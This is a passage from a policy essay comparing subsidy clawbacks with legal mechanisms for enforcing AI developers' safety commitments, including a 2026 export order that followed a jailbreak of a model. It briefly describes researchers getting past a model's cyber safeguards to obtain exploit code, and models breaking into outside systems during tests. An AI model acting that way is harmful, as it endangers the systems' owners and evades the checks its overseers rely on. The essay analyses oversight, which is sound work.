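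The threat of a clawback may also have been too mild for companies to notice. Maryland's Department of Commerce lists later cases in which it recovered money. Northrop Grumman had to repay $149,250 of a $7.5 million tax credit, about 2 percent, after falling 199 positions short across three projects. The software company Tenable repaid $142,945 of a $2 million award. Altimmune, a smaller company, had to return its whole incentive with interest, a total of $98,526.

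### California's audited tax credit

California has had much better results. Its California Competes Tax Credit, which replaced an older program in 2013, gives companies credits against state income tax in return for jobs and investment. *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* (Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) found that employment in the state grew 11 to 32 percent more at companies that qualified for consideration than at those that narrowly missed qualifying.

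They could make this comparison because of how the state screens applications. Each company says how much credit it wants and what it will do in return, and officials calculate a score:

score = credit requested / (new pay + new investment over five years).

A company that asks for $1 million and offers $12 million in pay and $8 million in investment scores 0.05. A lower score is better because the state gets more pay and investment per dollar of credit. Officials rank the applications from the lowest score upward and shortlist them until the requests add up to twice the round's budget. They then look closely at the shortlisted companies and choose among them, favoring those whose plans seem to depend on the credit.

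Companies can't aim for the line, because its position depends on what every other company asks for. Those just on either side of it should therefore be very similar, apart from their chance of getting the credit. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It addresses the problem with the matched studies, which is that companies that seek subsidies may already differ from those that don't. The comparison is imperfect because some applicants could go through to the second stage whatever their score, including companies whose executives certified that they would otherwise take the project to another state.

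The estimates range from 11 to 32 percent because the methods differ. Some use only the applicants nearest the cutoff, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves few companies. Others use all the applicants and account for the many that applied more than once. The researchers prefer the estimate of 30 percent. They found little sign that the companies had moved the jobs from other states.

The contracts are strict. Each runs for five years and sets yearly milestones for jobs, wages and investment. A company that misses a milestone can't claim that year's credit until it catches up. The state's tax agency audits companies and can take back credits they have already used, including when a company fails to keep the jobs for three years after the contract ends. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the state recaptured 37 percent of the credits it had offered, although the most common outcome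 for a company was no recapture.

*A Hiring Incentive that Works* (2023), by the same team led by David Neumark, attributes this success to a combination of three things: officials could choose companies that the credit was likely to influence, they monitored those companies closely, and they could recover the money through the clawback.

Their method can't separate these, because a company just below the line had a chance of getting the whole package and one just above it usually got none of it. No company received the credit without the audits and the recapture terms. The careful selection could explain most of the effect by itself. If officials are good at finding companies whose decisions an incentive would change, they can exceed Bartik's percentages without ever taking money back.

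The California credit is also closer to pay-for-performance than to a pure clawback. For the first five years, a company gets each year's credit only after it has met the milestone. The state needs to recover money mainly when an audit finds a problem or when the jobs disappear afterward. So the study is better evidence for paying after companies perform and checking carefully than for paying up front and threatening to take the money back.

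Neumark and colleagues warn that a much larger program might not produce the same results, because officials may have been choosing from a limited number of companies ready to grow. A safety program for a handful of frontier developers would give an agency even fewer companies to choose from.

To isolate the effect of a clawback, a state would have to offer the same subsidy to similar companies and decide by lottery which contracts included a repayment clause. None of these studies had such a comparison. An American car manufacturer came closer in an experiment with its dealers.

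### Prepaid bonuses at car dealerships

The manufacturer, which the researchers call CarCo, paid its dealers monthly bonuses for selling enough cars. Some of its executives had read that people work harder to avoid losing money they already have than to gain the same amount. They proposed paying the bonuses at the start of the month and taking them back from dealers who missed their targets. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank persuaded the company to test the idea first, as they describe in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (2025).

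The test covered 294 dealers and $66 million in bonuses. Each dealer had separate monthly targets for two groups of models, set at 110 percent of its average sales for that calendar month over the previous four years. Meeting the target earned a typical dealer about $22,300 for one group of models and $12,000 for the other. The researchers randomly assigned 140 dealers to receive the bonus in advance, while the other 154 were still paid after the month ended. Both sets of dealers were offered the same amounts.

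Over the next four months, the prepaid dealers sold an average of 2.31 fewer cars a month than they would have otherwise, a drop of 3.8 percent. If prepayment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. The result is therefore only suggestive, but it gave CarCo no reason to adopt the plan.

Pierce and colleagues think the dealers got better at avoiding losses but not at selling cars. With the larger bonus at stake, fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target. Some made the extra sales, while others sold fewer of those cars, and some evidence suggests that they gave up on that target and turned to the other group of models. Average sales in the large-bonus group hardly changed, and sales in the small-bonus group fell.

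The researchers also show that a clawback can discourage useful risks even when there is only one target. Suppose a dealer has to sell ten cars to keep its bonus. It can choose a safe plan that always sells ten, or a riskier one that sells between seven and fourteen, with an average of 10.5. The riskier plan is better for the manufacturer, but a dealer that hates giving money back will choose the safe one.

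The John Locke Foundation, a think tank, cited an early version of the experiment, which had found a 5 percent drop, as another reason for governments to avoid clawbacks and try contracts that pay for success. The experiment gives some support to paying later. But it didn't test whether a clawback is better than no condition at all, because the dealers in the comparison group also lost their bonus if they missed the target. A state choosing between a grant with a clawback and an unconditional grant therefore can't learn much from it.

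There are other reasons for caution. Only 24 percent of eligible dealers agreed to take part. Most dealerships are privately owned and run by small teams, so they may react to a loss more like a person than like a large corporation. The dealers didn't need the advance to do their work, whereas a manufacturer may need a grant to build its plant. Every dealer was able to repay, unlike Evergreen Solar. Pierce and colleagues also cite a review that found an average effect close to zero in other field tests of prepaid bonuses.

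The shifting of effort seems the effect most likely to carry over to AI. A developer that owes $1 million for each missed test will run the tests. If the few people who run them also look for dangers that no contract lists, the developer may take them off that work to meet the deadline. The agency would see full compliance and have no record of the research that stopped.

### Whether companies promise less

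A company can also avoid a penalty by promising less. Hyman and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. In California, a company that misses a milestone even slightly loses that year's credit, so companies may choose cautious milestones and then exceed them easily. Hyman and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

A simple calculation suggests that it depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the state pays the manufacturer $10,000 in advance for each job it promises. The company expects to end up with between 300 and 600 workers, with every number equally likely, and the promise itself won't change how many it hires. If *g* is the payment per promised job and *k* the repayment per missing job, the company gains by raising its promise *J* as long as

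*g* > *k* × (the chance of ending up with fewer than *J* workers).

Under a proportional clawback without interest, *k* is also $10,000. At worst, the company returns what it received for the extra job, so it might as well promise 600. If it must repay $20,000 for each missing job, it promises 450, where it has an even chance of falling short. At $40,000, it promises 375.

Weak enforcement undoes this. If the state collects only 45 percent of the time, as in the earlier example about moving jobs abroad, the $20,000 penalty costs the company $9,000 on average, so it goes back to promising 600.

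So a mild clawback can lead companies to promise too much, while a harsh one can lead them to make modest promises that they nearly always keep. The share of companies that meet their targets is therefore a poor measure of a program. If a state doubled its penalties and that share rose from 63 to 80 percent, the companies might have hired more people, or they might have promised fewer jobs. In their study of listed companies, Dong and colleagues found that companies that had issued their own press releases about a subsidy were less likely to meet the target, probably because they issued them for large subsidies with ambitious targets.

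A smaller promise isn't always a loss, since a town that plans schools and roads around 375 jobs is better off than one that plans for 600 and gets 450. But a developer can weaken a safety pledge by making its wording vaguer, which is harder to notice than a lower number. An agency that asked developers to put money behind their promises should expect more cautious ones.

The agency could prevent this by writing the conditions itself, as Texas does for data centers. A developer would then decide only whether to sign.

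### A model of voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study what would happen if AI developers could choose whether to make a binding safety commitment, with penalties only for those that made one and broke it. The results come from a mathematical model, not from observing real companies.

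In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Each either takes safety precautions throughout or never does. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast. But if it wins, there is a probability *p* that it has a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

The two developers share the prize whether both are careful or both are careless. If both are careless, they reach it *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Ignoring smaller costs, the pair does better by being careful when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

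Each developer is more tempted to be careless, because a careless developer beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Carelessness therefore spreads until *p* reaches a higher level, 1 − 1/(3*s*). The table shows both boundaries for a careless developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, the speed used in the paper's main examples.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe winner | What is better for the two developers together | What spreads without commitments or penalties |
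|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33 to 78 percent | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 78 percent | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Intervention is needed only in the middle row. Han and colleagues added a stage before the race in which each developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment holds only if both agree. If one of them then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheater by slowing it down. A developer that declines to commit is not punished, however careless it is. They then calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best.

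Making commitments available reduced careless behavior in the middle row for most strengths of punishment. When the risk was in the lower part of that range, the most successful developers committed, kept their word with others who had committed, and punished cheats. When facing a developer that refused to commit, they skipped precautions too, so refusing did not give it a careful rival to beat. The logic is similar in Anthropic's current promise to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make a strong case. Safety results were much the same in a variant where developers willing to commit stayed careful against everyone.

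Han and colleagues also modeled punishing every careless developer, whether or not it had made a commitment. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, developers were careful even when the risk was low. Han and colleagues treat this as a loss because it slows down useful innovation. Voluntary commitments avoided this loss, but they worked less well when punishing a developer for breaking its commitment harmed the punisher too much, because some developers then made commitments and broke them.

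Enforcement is much easier in the model than it has been for subsidies. Cheating is always detected, and a penalty slows the cheater during the race, whereas a clawback recovers money afterward. The model's institution has no local jobs to protect and can't be persuaded to amend the agreement. There are also too few real developers to behave like the model's population of 100, which learns by imitation.

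The most serious problem is that the model assumes a disaster costs the careless developer its own gains and hurts nobody outside the race. This is why it can imply that a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable and that careless developers should be left alone. A government that counted the harm to everyone else would set the limit on acceptable risk far lower, and it could hardly let the developers taking the greatest risks avoid a penalty by declining to sign.

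## AI commitments that already carry legal consequences

Han and colleagues imagined an institution that punishes developers only for breaking commitments they chose to make. The US Commerce Department now has roughly this power over Anthropic, as do two state attorneys general over OpenAI. California and the European Union can fine developers for how they manage severe risks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers about safety. Each of these arrangements has some features of a subsidy clawback but not all of them.

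### The order that shut down two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

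On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it immediately needs a license for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

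Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it turned off both models for every customer worldwide.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

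Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine abilities. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others can easily repeat them, and the government has not published any evidence against them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

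The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law covers the release of "technology," and a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

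Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's authority at least plausible. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, was more doubtful and called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

Anthropic obeyed immediately and argued afterward, whereas Owens-Brockway could contest its $4 million repayment for years before the Michigan appeal court ruled. The government usually has to wait for its money while a company disputes a financial penalty, but a company under a ban loses sales until the dispute ends, so it has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it would win.

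### What Anthropic promised in June 2026

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the withdrawal letter names three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for security risks and fix them without waiting to be asked, to help the government develop standards for releasing the company's models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

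Anthropic published a fuller list the same day. It promised to:

- give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing;
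- set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it;
- work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding.

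### A conditional benefit worth keeping

Viewed as an incentive agreement, the arrangement gave Anthropic permission to offer its models without an export license in return for promises. The Commerce Department can cancel that permission if Anthropic breaks those promises. This is closer to rescission than to a clawback, because the government can stop future sales but does not recover what Anthropic has already earned.

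The benefit is much larger than most subsidies. The hypothetical developer in the earlier delayed-release example would lose about $166 million in profit over an 18-day shutdown. Commerce took a single evening to impose an actual shutdown of that length. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar actions could occur again and could significantly damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

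An American developer also can't avoid export law by declining a grant. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models' distribution (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing what could happen to developers that ignored a June 2 executive order that set up voluntary government testing before release. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic's example two weeks earlier may have made refusing less attractive, though OpenAI might have agreed without it.

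The arrangement also allows better measurement than most safety pledges. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, can examine the models and safeguards directly instead of relying on a company's account of them.

### No criteria and no process

What would count as a breach is unclear. On July 30, a month after making its commitments, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. An official could argue that the company failed to detect a security risk proactively, since some of the incidents were months old. Anthropic could answer that it searched for the incidents and reported them, as it had promised. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reinstating the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms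 of the commitments remain undisclosed.

The evidence on the original order is no clearer. Kessler testified that the government had assessed the risk itself, and he named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Kessler also said that no other departments had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

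The penalty affected many people who had made no promise. Customers lost the models without warning. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In an August 3 letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators argued that unpredictable orders would push customers toward Chinese models. A state that bills a manufacturer for jobs it promised but did not deliver disrupts the manufacturer's customers much less.

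Subsidy officials are usually too lenient because they want to keep a local employer, whereas the worry here is that the government will be too harsh. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and he called the order "standardless." That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, since the jailbreak was real. But a company can't tell whether it would lose its permission for breaking a promise or for displeasing the president, and a penalty for displeasing him gives it no extra reason to be careful.

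The Atlantic Council proposes a more formal version, in which CAISI would review a model's safety and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict the model only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The Council also warns that developers may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger an order. Anthropic has promised to report jailbreaks to the same department that can shut down its models, so it already has a reason to classify a borderline finding as minor.

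The senators asked the administration to explain its criteria, legal authority and appeal process within 30 days. The June executive order had set an August 1 deadline for a process to decide which models the government should test. That date passed without a publicly confirmed framework, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

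OpenAI negotiated for more than a year and made its promises before it received the benefit. A nonprofit had controlled the company since its early days, and investors wanted ordinary shares. Because the nonprofit's assets legally belonged to its charitable mission, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. On October 28, 2025, Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI then turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

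Under the terms Jennings published, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

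The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not the corporation's, but can attend the corporation's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI had one year to give the nonprofit at least two directors, including that chair, who do not serve on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

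Several of these terms are easy to check. Anyone can compare two lists of directors, and a prosecutor can ask whether OpenAI gave notice of a change. It would be much harder to prove that a director who voted to release a model was thinking about revenue. The committee has real power, but the terms don't say when it must use that power. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved its release, OpenAI would still have followed the procedure.

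Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta had most of their leverage before October 28. OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money, and SoftBank had made a large part of its planned investment depend on it. Once the company had issued shares and spent the proceeds, the deal was hard to reverse. The attorneys general announced no fixed payment for a breach. They would have to go to court, probably to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, and they can also use their general powers over charities. Their position resembles that of a town that has already built the road to a new factory and can still sue the company but has nothing left to withhold from it.

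The undertakings are better protected from political change than the White House commitments were, because OpenAI made them to two elected officials in different states. They are also harder for OpenAI to change than its Preparedness Framework. The company can revise the framework's thresholds on its own, but it can't quietly abolish the committee that can overrule them.

### State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

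California has gone further by making every large developer's framework enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer assesses the risk, decides on safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and may not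 make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework.

California's statute requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the state doesn't have to prove that a public statement was a promise or that anyone relied on it, which is where Ypsilanti Township's case failed. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

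That is very little money for a frontier developer, so the fine provides almost no financial deterrent. Delaying a release for 30 days would cost the hypothetical developer $277 million. Even if California were certain to catch violations, it would have to prove about 277 of them for the fines to match that sum. Beyond the fine, a lawsuit would embarrass the developer and might help people it had harmed to sue.

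Measurement is the other weak point, because SB 53 requires no independent audit. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Beyond that, the state relies mainly on what developers publish and on reports from employees, whom the law protects if they report certain dangers.

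The first public dispute arose within weeks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this, relying on the interpretation described earlier of its own ambiguous wording. A court might reject that interpretation, but the dispute shows why a developer that can be fined for breaking its own rules would prefer to write vague ones.

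SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. A developer could therefore drop a difficult promise before having to act on it, and the attorney general would have no power to stop it. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no good evidence that the law caused the change, but the law did make it riskier to leave in place a promise the company might break.

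Developers can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote compliance frameworks that are separate from their voluntary policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. If an ambitious promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general may first have to argue about which document the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature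 passed in June 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

Both laws face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state regulation of AI, partly through federal lawsuits. The order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, in return for federal reporting rules and independent verification.

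### The European Union's larger fines

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

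A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market.

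A fine can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion. Even with only a 50 percent chance of detection and a 50 percent chance of enforcement, the hypothetical developer would expect to pay $375 million, so it would wait the 30 days. However, because the limit depends on the previous year's revenue, the fine is a weaker deterrent for fast-growing companies, and frontier developers grow very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate for a full year, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, which is less than the 30-day delay would cost.

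The Commission can also inspect a model directly, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Lutnick used the same kind of penalty, but the Act sets out grounds for it. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

One provision comes especially close to an enforceable pledge. If the Commission has identified a systemic risk, a developer can offer commitments to reduce it. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the matter, and a developer that breaks them risks a fine. Anthropic's deal with Commerce followed the same sequence of a threatened restriction, an offer and a conditional release, but the European rules would produce a formal decision that a court could read.

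Safety is also hard to measure under the Act. A developer can follow the code's procedures and still conclude, on weak evidence, that its model is acceptably safe, and an official who disagrees will face the same problems METR had with Anthropic's risk report. The Commission may also hesitate to withdraw a model that many European companies use. It has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

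### Misleading statements and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer outside all these arrangements can still face legal action for misleading its customers. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices. The agency can act on such a statement even if the company has signed no contract and accepted no conditions.

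The FTC's case against Facebook shows how this can work. Facebook had told its users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed it to become public. In a 2012 settlement, it accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019, the agency accused it of breaking that order, and Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue.

The large penalty came only after the second violation. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its most common way of recovering consumers' money directly in court. A first case therefore tends to end in an order, which commonly lasts 20 years. A company that violates the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. In effect, the order makes a public promise enforceable, but seven years passed between Facebook's two settlements, and a frontier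 developer might release a dozen models in that time.

The wording of a safety pledge matters here as it did in Michigan, because a claim to have tested a model is much easier to disprove than a stated intention to test one. The agency would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers. A business choosing a model to handle confidential files probably cares whether the developer protects it against intruders. It is less obvious that someone using a chatbot to plan meals relied on a promise about catastrophic risk.

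In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a request for evidence and doesn't mean either company broke the law, but it gives the agency access to internal records. Wang and colleagues lacked that access when they graded the White House commitments from published statements.

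Because this route depends on misleading statements, it gives companies a perverse incentive to say less about safety. A developer with no framework and no public claims would face little risk of FTC action, so the agency's power works best alongside a law like SB 53 that requires developers to publish a safety framework.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

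Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The agency could offer guidance, but the developer could ignore it and would not need the agency's approval.

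A developer that refused access would receive a notice from the attorney general and have seven days to comply. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without that guidance. The condition is easy to test, since the NSA will know whether it has received the model. But the hypothetical developer makes about $9.2 million a day in profit by releasing early, so the minimum fine would take only about 1 percent of that. A court would have to set the daily fine far above the minimum to deter an early release.

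A companion bill from Warner would instead deny a tax break, bonus depreciation, to AI data centers that lack a high-level green-building certificate or an approved equivalent. Bonus depreciation lets companies deduct much of the cost of certain equipment in the year they start using it. The bill's condition is unrelated to model safety, but Congress could require a certificate of model-weight security in the same way. The bill would also void nondisclosure agreements that hide certain data on large data centers' power and water use. A similar provision could help with the secrecy around state exemptions.

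Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three broader proposals on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
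- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions caused to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would work like pay-for-performance, except that the reward would be permission to release a model instead of money. This is much stronger than a clawback if the regulator's tests are good. If the tests are poor, the regulator could hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the dangerous model's developer could then cite the approval in its defense.

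### How the arrangements compare with a clawback

The table compares these arrangements with a typical subsidy clawback. The subsidy row is based on the cases in earlier sections, and matching the other rows to the clawback's five parts is an inference.

| Arrangement | Promise | Benefit at stake | Measurement | Cost of a breach | Who decides to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy clawback | Usually a number, such as 500 jobs by a set date | Grant or tax break | Payroll and tax records | Repayment of some or all of the benefit | The agency, which may lower the target instead |
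| Commerce and Anthropic | Detect risks, cooperate on releases, report malicious activity | Freedom to offer models without an export license | Government testing, with no published standard | A new license requirement, which could shut a model down | The commerce secretary, with no set process |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Nonprofit control, and a committee that can halt releases | The restructuring, which OpenAI already has | OpenAI's committee, and notice to the states | No set sum; probably a court order | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
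| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | None | Company reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | None | Company reports to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Access to the European market | Company reports and the Commission's own inspections | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, or loss of the market | The European Commission, subject to appeal |
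| FTC Act | No misleading statements | None | Subpoenas and testimony | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | The FTC |
| Secure AI Act (proposed) | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | None | The NSA knows whether it has the model | At least $100,000 a day | The US attorney general |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Show that a model is fit for release | Permission to release it | Federal evaluations | No release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

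## Harm that repayment cannot undo

Most of these arrangements penalize a developer after it has broken a rule. For job subsidies, penalizing a company afterward is usually good enough. If the manufacturer employs 300 people instead of 500 and returns $2 million of its first payment, the state can offer the money to another employer. Families may still have moved to town for jobs that never appeared, but the state ends up roughly where it would have been if it had agreed to a smaller plant.

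Suppose instead that a developer neglects its security and thieves copy its model weights. Even if the state collects every dollar it is owed, the thieves will still have a working model that the developer can't switch off. The damage from a large cyberattack is partly reparable. A hospital can rebuild its computers, but it can't go back and treat the patients it turned away that week, and no payment can bring back any who died.

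Repayment also goes to the state rather than to the people harmed. A developer with a $625 million tax exemption might skip the required tests, and criminals might then use its model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals and businesses. The clawback would return $625 million to the state and nothing to the victims, who would have to sue separately. If the developer couldn't pay everyone, the state's claim would compete with theirs, so the clawback could leave them worse off. A contract could prevent this by directing the repayment to a compensation fund.

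Because outsiders bear most of the harm, a developer may also take risks that make sense only for itself. In the earlier example, a full quarter's delay cost the developer $850 million, and it could lose at most $675 million by releasing early. Suppose the extra testing would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the delay would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm at a cost of $850 million, but the developer would still release the model early.

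### Foxconn's 13,000 jobs

Subsidy deals can also harm people who never signed them. In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced that it would build a $10 billion flat-screen factory in the village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and employ 13,000 people there. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. Schulz's *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (2026) puts the deal at $4 billion, which includes local tax incentives and road spending (State of Wisconsin, *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*, 2021).

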